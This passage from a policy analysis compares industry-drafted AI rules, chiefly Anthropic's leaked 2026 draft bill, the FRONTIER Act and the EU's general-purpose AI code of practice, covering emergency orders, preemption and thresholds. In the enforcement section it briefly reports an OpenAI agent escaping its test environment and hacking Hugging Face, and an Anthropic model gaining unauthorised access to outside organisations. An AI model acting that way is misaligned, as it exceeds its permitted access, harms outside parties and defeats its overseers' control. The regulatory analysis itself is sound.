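Although the consultation was voluntary, developers had strong reasons to take part. The FDA could already remove unsafe food from sale, and it could require full approval if it decided that a new substance in a plant was a food additive. Food processors were also reluctant to buy a crop that the agency had not looked at.

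In 2016, the National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that these foods were worse for health than conventional ones. That is reassuring about the foods, but it is weaker evidence that the consultation made them safe, since they might have been just as safe without it.

### Why only one of them became law

The carmakers had promised to meet a numerical target by a set date, and official figures made it clear that they would miss it. The Commission had said in advance how it would respond, so people expected it to propose a law. The FDA's consultation had no such target, and nearly all companies took part, so supporters of a compulsory rule had no offender to point to. The rule would have changed little unless a future company refused to consult.

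Political will also mattered. The FDA thought it already had the legal power to issue its rule without Congress, but the proposal still lapsed after a change of president. Europe needed agreement between governments and the European Parliament, which was much harder, yet it had a law a little over two years after the Commission's announcement.

In its current form, the September accord is closer to the FDA's consultation. A signatory that hires an auditor by December 31 keeps that promise, however little the auditor does or finds. The accord also lacks the background powers that made the FDA's invitation hard to refuse, unless companies fear another use of export controls. The most visible failure would be a serious incident at a company whose auditor had found no problems, but that would come only after the harm. The White House could get an earlier warning if it asked signatories to publish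 their audit results by a fixed date and committed to supporting a law if they didn't.

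## A company writes a bill: Anthropic's 2026 draft and the FRONTIER Act

By October 2026, members of Congress had at least two detailed bills on frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, after publishing an earlier version for comment. Anthropic had written the other bill and shown it privately to a few congressional offices. Its bill is a clear case of industry drafting, and it is unusually easy to judge because a public bill on the same subject already existed.

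### The public draft and its revision

Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. According to the think tank LawAI, he persuaded Trahan, of Massachusetts, who wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act. On June 4 they and four colleagues published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill.

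The draft ran to 269 pages. DLA Piper's *US Federal* lists titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The frontier AI title would have required safety frameworks, outside audits and whistleblower protections. Roll Call highlighted the three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, which had already brought Trahan considerable criticism. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its sweeping preemption meant it would do more harm than good as written.

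Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has 74 pages and no section on whistleblowers. The June preemption, which had drawn objections, covered AI development in general and had an end date. The new one covers only three named subjects but does not expire. Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with helping to improve the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

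Much of the FRONTIER Act's wording comes from state laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Its rule on schedules for reporting internal-use risk follows New York's. But the sponsors also fixed a gap that New York and Illinois had copied. Under the Act, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and the developer has 72 hours to report it.

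A developer that gives trusted partners confidential access for security reasons can delay publishing its transparency report if it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time access begins.

### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for federal rules that went beyond transparency. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that Congress should not override state law unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and that any preemption should be "surgical". The company then turned the framework into a bill and gave it to a few offices.

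Politico published the confidential text on October 16. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it was genuine and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the draft differently in a December post, which appears in full, in Chinese translation, in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He wrote that some congressional offices had asked for the framework in formal language, and that he had told his team to provide it to show that the company was serious. He did not consider the result a complete proposal, or even a starting point for debate about what AI safety law in 2027 should look like. He accepted responsibility for two mistakes: the text looked like a finished bill, and its preemption was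 too broad. He said he had not read it himself because the company was not making a major push to pass it.

The request from Congress is plausible and fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying. The rest of the explanation is less convincing. A congressional office that received the text could have introduced it regardless of what Amodei intended, and the spokesperson had told reporters that Congress should act on the policies in it. If the company meant the text only as a contribution to a longer discussion, a list of principles would have served that purpose with less risk. Amodei now seems to agree, suggesting that an informal framework might be a better way to work with Congress.

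He also said that Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to California's SB 53. The legislature's analysis names only three advocacy groups as the bill's source, so a company's drafting may have played a larger part than the official record suggests. By his account, the bill's authors then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral.

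Within three days, publication had prompted Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, to call the federal draft's preemption language "not precise enough" and promise to revise it. Congressional offices may have raised the same objection in private, but no such exchange is public.

### The two bills compared

The table's entries for Anthropic's draft follow Politico's account and Hashim's (2026) *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

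| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which developers does it cover? | Any that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Frontier developers, whose models outside evaluators would assess periodically |
| Who can block a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
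| On what showing? | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for up to 45 days | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control |
| What must a court weigh? | Whether a final order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful | Every question without deference to Commerce or the evaluators, plus the harm that blocking would cause |
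| Which state laws does it displace? | Those that put new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk | Mostly the same laws, plus any state law or court order that suspends a model over catastrophic risk |
| Can an agency update the standards? | Yes, with a yearly review, but it can only raise the thresholds for coverage | No; Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

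The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending to decide which developers have heavier duties. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. California's law uses only revenue. A research company that spends billions on training but has only just begun to sell anything could escape California's heavier duties but not the federal ones. A profitable company that trained one frontier model cheaply could face California's heavier duties but escape the federal ones.

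The largest developers would also have to convince licensed outside assessors that their safeguards are adequate. Under the act, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. This is a real standard, which the state laws lack, but it could be loose. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 10% chance of a $500 billion disaster.

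Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall but better in three areas: developers' own security, containment failure, and automated AI research. A containment failure occurs when a model gets out of the environment in which its developer is supposed to keep it. In automated AI research, models do the work of building their successors. The FRONTIER Act does require large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, and its emergency orders can reach internal use. But it has no section on automated research, which could make a model more dangerous within months and before anyone outside the company sees it. A legislator could add all three parts of Anthropic's draft to the FRONTIER Act without adopting the rest.

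### Stopping a dangerous model

If an outside evaluator discovers on a Monday that a model due for release that Friday could help a novice make a dangerous virus, either bill would give the evaluator 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can then issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too immediate to wait. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary must publish a final order with written reasons. That order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding. The penalty for violating an order is up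 to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

To block a model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to prepare its own case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and persuade a federal judge. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, told followers that the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it does not require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

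*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Cimino's answer. He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He said the company would keep discussing the point.

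This reply justifies a role for the courts but doesn't answer Calvin's objection. A list that includes only the drawbacks of blocking encourages the developer's lawyers to argue only about those, even though a judge who has already found an imminent risk of mass casualties arguably has the danger in mind. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence, which Cimino's reply on blocking did not offer.

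Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected to the comparison with workplace safety. He argued that a factory accident is an ordinary harm that regulators can weigh against benefits, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to stop the model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. He also noted that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, so Cimino's own example comes close to the approach Mowshowitz wanted.

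The disagreement is largely about who should bear the cost of waiting. If *p* is the chance that the model is as dangerous as the evaluator thinks, *H* is the harm it would then do before a court could rule, and *C* is the cost of a pause over the same period, the government should block first when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a ten-day pause would cost $200 million. To justify it, the government would need to be at least 20% sure of a $1 billion harm, but only 0.4% sure of a $50 billion harm. The argument for blocking first is strongest when a release can't be reversed, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. It is weaker when the developer can switch the model off in minutes, provided that someone would notice the problem before the harm happened.

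Amodei offered a different defence in December. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block releases may become careless about what it approves, while one that has to justify itself to a court tends to be stricter and more rigorous. The FRONTIER Act already contains most of the discipline he wants, because it requires written findings, a hearing and court review of final orders. His argument may hold for an agency that never has to explain itself, but it doesn't show that court review has to come before the block.

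Anthropic still has a legitimate worry about the FRONTIER Act. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. A Secretary could therefore shut a model down for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it before a judge. The hearing offers limited protection, because the Secretary appoints the hearing officer and needs only "adequate evidence". Anthropic had already seen how sudden a shutdown can be with the June export directive. Allowing a judge to review a provisional order within a few days, while it stayed in force, would address the risk of abuse and still let the Secretary act first.

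Hashim saw the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that an unpredictable administration had attacked. One difference between the bills doesn't fit that reading well. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft, according to Cimino, leaves export controls and other national security powers alone. A company concerned only with preventing a repeat of June's events would have wanted the FRONTIER Act's clause, although officials could probably get around it by giving a different reason for a restriction.

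### The damage threshold as a test for blocking

Critics also thought the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion was too high. Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the figures from California law, that they did not limit companies' liability, and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz answered that the figures had always been a compromise with industry, and that the politics had changed after incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face.

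The numbers come from California's law, but that does not explain why they suit this purpose. California uses them to determine which risks a company has to plan for and report on, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may stop a release. A threshold that is reasonable for planning and reporting may be far too high for intervention. For example, a model likely to shut down one city's hospitals for a day might cause 30 deaths, but Commerce could not ask for an order to stop its release.

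The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, since its emergency orders use the same figures. However, it covers more kinds of danger, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its test may also be easier to meet, because it asks for a "present or impending" catastrophic risk and defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the harm. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be months away. Cimino's willingness to reconsider the thresholds therefore partly answers a problem that both bills share.

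### Floors and ceilings

A federal rule that developers must report incidents within 72 hours can be either a floor, which would still let New York demand a report within 24 hours, or a ceiling, which would not. A separate clause on preemption decides which it is, and the wording of the 72-hour rule is the same either way.

Suppose that *f* is the strictness of the federal rule and *s* is the strictness that a particular state would choose. Developers in that state then face

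- floor: the larger of *f* and *s*
- ceiling: *f*

Making a given federal rule a ceiling on state law can never result in stricter regulation than making it a floor. So anyone who supports a ceiling for the sake of safety has to believe that Congress would accept a stricter federal rule in return.

For frontier models, the federal rule would have to be much stricter. A developer usually trains one model and sells it in every state, so it will often follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If Congress would pass a floor at 3 and the strictest state is at 6, people in the other 49 states already get most of the benefit of the 6. A federal ceiling at 5 would therefore leave nearly everyone with less protection than the floor at 3, even though 5 is the stricter standard. This assumes that the developer doesn't withdraw from the strict state and that the state can enforce its law.

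The FRONTIER Act limits how strict state rules can be on only three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States keep their power over child protection, their own AI purchases, and laws that apply to businesses generally. Their attorneys general can also sue developers under the federal act, so many states could enforce the same federal duties.

Of the four measures that California's governor told agencies to study in September, the state could probably require only shutdown mechanisms under the FRONTIER Act. It might also be able to ban the release of dangerous models, since such a ban isn't on the Act's list of preempted measures, although a developer would surely argue that it conflicts with the federal system.

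The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the act would displace existing state laws. It bars states from enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on these subjects. Hashim takes this to displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which is the more likely reading, but a state could argue that duties already in force aren't new. The act could also leave a year in which no law requires large developers to have a safety framework. The preemption section has no start date, so it would normally take effect when the president signed the bill, but developers would have a year before they needed a federal framework.

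Anthropic's draft would have gone further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model. Cimino stressed that the draft preserved state liability law, under which victims can sue. But a lawsuit for damages comes after the harm, and the draft would have stopped states from suspending a model to prevent it. Whether blocking a model would become harder overall depends on how often state courts would have acted, which nobody knows, and how often federal courts would grant Commerce's petitions.

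Cimino conceded more on preemption than on any other point. He said the revised text would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. That would leave states more power over evaluators than the FRONTIER Act does. He also compared AI with nuclear plants and high-risk medical devices, where federal law already overrides much state regulation. The comparison works against the draft, because in those industries Congress also required federal approval before a plant can operate or a device can be sold. Mowshowitz made a similar point more bluntly, saying that Anthropic had promised to accept preemption only for a very strong federal standard and that the draft did not meet that condition.

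Amodei went further in December, writing that Anthropic would support federal rules mainly as a floor. In October, Cimino had still wanted common federal standards for public disclosure and incident reporting. Members of Congress will need to know whether Amodei's statement replaces that position or whether "mainly" leaves room for it.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say developers need a single clear standard instead of 50 different ones. This argument is weak for now, because only three states have frontier laws and their definitions are nearly identical. But the differences could grow. If ten states each required a separate annual audit and kept their own list of approved auditors, the same few specialists would spend much of their time repeating each other's work.

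Another argument for national rules is democratic. If developers follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, California's legislature can in effect regulate a model used in Ohio, where voters have no say in it. Catastrophic risks cross state borders, so deciding how much risk to accept seems to be a matter for Congress more than for any single state. Federal agencies can also draw on classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state office would rarely see.

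The political argument may be the strongest. As Cimino pointed out, some members of Congress won't vote for AI rules unless the same bill limits regulation elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act would let an official stop a dangerous model within hours, which no state law does. A safety advocate could reasonably accept the loss of some state power over audits to get that.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The coalition asked for a strong federal floor, mandatory independent audits and standards set by the government instead of the companies.

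A federal floor would address much of the industry's complaint about duplication if states recognized equivalent standards. States could accept a federal incident report or audit at least as demanding as their own, as California, New York and Illinois already allow in different ways. A federal ceiling is easiest to defend for matters such as the format and recipient of incident reports, where uniformity saves effort with little loss of safety. It is harder to defend for audits, because nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier developer looks like, and states could help find out by trying different versions.

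Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a Senate bill, and that companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft the public had not seen. A company that publicly accepts stricter state laws could still ask the senators to preempt them, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

### Changing the rules later

Any federal ceiling makes it more important that somebody can update the federal rules, because if neither the states nor the agency can respond to a new danger, only Congress can. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, objected to Anthropic's draft on this ground, arguing that a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

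Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thinks AI could be fully capable of improving itself by 2027. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the bill's problems beyond preemption. Amodei has also said that he always expected the necessary laws to become stricter over time.

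Neither answer meets Purser's objection. A later proposal would need another act of Congress, and companies content with a ceiling already in force would have good reason to oppose one. Cimino's promise to let states set standards for evaluators is the better answer because the states could still act, but it would not help decide what makes a model safe enough to release.

The FRONTIER Act does much more to keep its rules current. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, after public comment, and would have to review them every year. It could also revoke an assessor's licence if new technology made the assessor's methods obsolete.

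However, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. The department must review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency can let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower that threshold. If a company learned to match today's most capable models with 10²⁵ operations, its model would fall outside the act, and Commerce could not lower the threshold to cover it.

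## Codes written together with the regulated firms: the European approach

The FRONTIER Act would write most of its definitions into statute, so Congress would have to pass another law to correct them. The European Union's AI Act instead states developers' duties in a few broad sentences, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Participants can revise the code without a new law. Companies helped shape the code, but they could no longer negotiate the duties, because the act was already in force when drafting of the code began in September 2024.

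### What the act requires and what signing changes

The strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the developer must:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
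- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The code specifies how many days count as undue delay, which the article leaves open. A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code therefore covers stolen weights even when nobody is hurt, which California's law does not.

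A developer that signs the code can cite it as evidence that it meets the act's duties, but regulators don't have to assume that it complies. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates that "presumption of conformity". A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets the same duties by other adequate means.

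Suppose two developers each take 12 days to report stolen weights, and only one has signed the code. The signatory has broken its promise to report within five days, but that promise isn't law, so the Commission would still have to find that 12 days was an undue delay. It could also use the five days as a yardstick for the developer that didn't sign. Either developer could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

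### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The EU AI Act leaves open who should write a code. Under its *Article 56*, the AI Office may invite all developers of general-purpose models to help draw one up, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". Although the Commission could have asked the developers for a first draft, it appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to lead four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. The experts wrote the first draft, so the code isn't industry-drafted.

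Over 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). In each round, the chairs published a draft, participants sent written comments and attended working-group meetings, and the chairs met model providers in separate workshops before revising the text. The three drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

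The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all developers and 16 more for those whose models pose systemic risk. It had no performance indicators to let outsiders measure whether companies were keeping these commitments, and the chairs warned participants not to expect any in the final version. Article 56 calls for such indicators only "as appropriate", so leaving them out was lawful.

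Participants sent their last comments at the end of March. The chairs then wrote the final text without publishing a fourth draft. They missed the act's deadline of May 2 and finished on July 10, 2025. The final safety chapter has 10 commitments instead of 16, partly because the chairs merged some, so the lower number doesn't by itself mean a weaker code.

### Large-scale discrimination, draft by draft

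The list of risks that every signatory must assess determines what the rest of the safety chapter applies to. The treatment of large-scale discrimination, such as a model that systematically rejects job applicants from one ethnic group, changed greatly between the first draft and the final code.

| Text | Treatment of large-scale discrimination |
| --- | --- |
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks |
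| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the main list, but only if the discrimination is illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a second list, "for potential consideration" |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not one of the four named risks, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights and decide whether any is systemic |

The four risks that the final code names are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

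The change between the second and third drafts is the most informative because there is evidence of who wanted it. Under the third draft, a developer had to look for illegal discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", and the developer would have judged whether it met both conditions. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked for this change in identical words. Both groups behind the investigation campaign against corporate influence on EU policy.

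The papers show that the companies asked for the change, but not that the chairs made it for that reason. There was also a respectable argument for it, since the act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, cheap model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a large one. But the same definition expressly mentions harm to fundamental rights. The final code is a compromise. It is stricter than the third draft because signatories must consider such risks, but weaker than the second because they may conclude that none of them is systemic.

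Industry did not get everything it wanted. A participant from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted external evaluation. The final code nevertheless requires outside evaluators to test a systemic-risk model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. Companies did better on copyright. The second draft prohibited uses of a model that infringe copyright, while the third called for "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

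### The complaint of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their complaint in April 2025. By their count, the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations, but only the model providers could attend the workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited.

The other organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They couldn't unmute themselves in meetings or comment in writing, only react with emojis. Some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot passed before participants had seen the document under discussion. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that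 only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend, although it may be true of the written comments. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the developers.

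A better defence of the workshops is that the act treats developers differently and the chairs needed to know which tests were practical. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all. These arguments justify holding technical meetings with developers, but they don't justify withholding the minutes from everyone else. Sources told the two groups that participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them.

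Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting, and planned a complaint to the European Ombudsman. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, and one of its two partners, the think tank CEPS, had several large technology companies as paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised the written comments. Summaries can leave out inconvenient points, though nobody has produced an example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest.

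Publishing the drafts let outsiders see that discrimination had moved from one list to another and object while the chairs could still respond, as eight current and former members of the European Parliament did. Outsiders could not have noticed such a change in the American framework of August 2026, which was unpublished. However, the European drafts don't record who asked for each change, and in this case that information came from leaked papers.

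The last stage was the least open. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), by a former Commission director and a policy researcher, alleges that only a few American companies had seen the latest version of the text. The article includes no documents to prove this. Even if no company had such access, the public had no chance to comment on changes made between March and July. The Commission could have easily fixed much of this by publishing the written comments, the workshop minutes and a short explanation of each major change.

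### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, as it had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final. Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list either.

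The need for signatures gave the companies influence even though they didn't write the drafts. Let *K* be the cost to a company of following the code, and *A* the cost of proving compliance in some other way, including any extra risk of a fine. On cost alone, the company signs if

*K* ≤ *A*

If *A* is 8, a company will sign a code that costs it 5, and the chairs could make the code considerably stricter before the company refused to sign. If the company expects lenient treatment and puts *A* at 4, it won't sign the same code. So the strictest code that companies will accept depends on how harshly they expect to be treated if they refuse.

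In early 2025 companies could only guess at *A*, because the Commission could not fine them for more than another year. The US government was also pressing the Commission to soften the code, which gave companies some reason to guess low. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that European officials made matters worse by treating signatures from large American companies as the measure of success. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the chairs didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

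Signatories also gain some say over how officials apply the code. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. This resembles the private understanding that American developers may build up through government reviews, except that the Commission publishes the taskforce's rules and membership.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines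 d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions from the EU AI Office about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office acted because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Both companies faced this closer scrutiny even though they had signed the code.

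Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. It requires developers to address risks that stem from a model's "development", which suggests it covers internal tests. But its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If a court reads that exception broadly, a developer could argue that its most dangerous internal experiments fall outside the act until release. The code can't resolve this, because it only explains duties the act already imposes.

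The Commission has also started to talk about its strongest powers. In September, Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). But the steps reported so far are requests for information, which give little indication of how the Commission would treat a developer that refused to cooperate or whose safeguards proved inadequate.

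### What the omnibus changed

Just before enforcement began, the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the digital omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027 and the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, but it changed the status of codes.

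Under the original act, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision giving the code "general validity" across the EU. Nemitz and Oueslati had urged the Commission to use this power, if necessary with a stricter text and without the companies' signatures. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that power. The stated reason is that codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval isn't strictly necessary. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the act's duties and publish its assessment.

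This probably weakens the Commission in the next negotiation. A company has a reason to accept a moderately strict code if officials could otherwise impose one, and officials no longer can. The Commission can still write common rules of its own if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. But the Commission and the member states' AI Board have already declared the present code adequate, so they would first have to reverse that decision.

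A member of the European Parliament complained that the act requires developers to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date, while the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to justify its position. If the Commission is right, it is much like the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who can accept or reject a budget but can't amend it. The comparison isn't exact, because the Commission's AI Office ran the drafting process and could raise objections during it.

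### The disinformation code, 2018 to 2025

The EU had already spent several years turning one voluntary code into something closer to law. In 2018 the Commission asked online platforms to agree on a code against disinformation and said it might propose regulation if the results were poor. The companies wrote the code themselves, and Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed it that October. A panel of academics, journalists and consumer groups had reviewed the text and concluded that it had no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement. The code was not legally binding, and the companies reported on their own progress.

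The Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and found that signatories applied it unevenly and that their reports were hard to compare. It then issued guidance on what a better code should contain. The June 2022 version had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, and its 34 signatories included fact-checkers and civil society groups as well as platforms. They promised regular reports with data for individual countries. The code was still voluntary, and each signatory chose which commitments to accept.

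The Digital Services Act became law the same year. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and lets them use a code of conduct as one way to do so. In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators accepted the disinformation code for this purpose, with effect from July 1. Since then, the act's yearly independent audits must also check whether a large platform is keeping the commitments it signed. Breaking a commitment still isn't an offence in itself, but it can count as evidence that the platform isn't reducing its risks.

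Signatories had to state again which commitments they accepted before the change took effect, and several large platforms dropped some of theirs. Google withdrew from the commitments on fact-checking after telling the Commission that adding fact-checks to search results and YouTube videos would not be appropriate or effective. The research group Democracy Reporting International found that the large platforms had signed up to about 31% fewer measures than in 2022, with cuts to those on fact-checking and political advertising.

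The European audits may have led companies to withdraw promises they had made before anyone audited them. The timing fits, but American politics had also changed. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, where the European audits had no force. The audits and the political change happened too close together to tell how much each contributed.

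Leaving a code doesn't release a company from the law behind it. Twitter, now X, left the disinformation code in May 2023. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for its misleading blue checkmarks, its poor advertising archive and its barriers to researchers' access to data. Meta, which refused to sign the AI code, is likewise still bound by the AI Act.

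Companies have a harder time narrowing their commitments under the AI code, because they sign whole chapters instead of picking individual commitments. But a company can still leave out two of the three chapters, as xAI did. Keeping the code strong will be harder at the next revision, since companies will have seen how the AI Office treats signatories and non-signatories. If Meta, which did not sign, gets through its first inspections with little trouble, the current signatories will have good reason to ask for a weaker text.

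## Company-drafted laws on privacy, ride-hailing and chemicals

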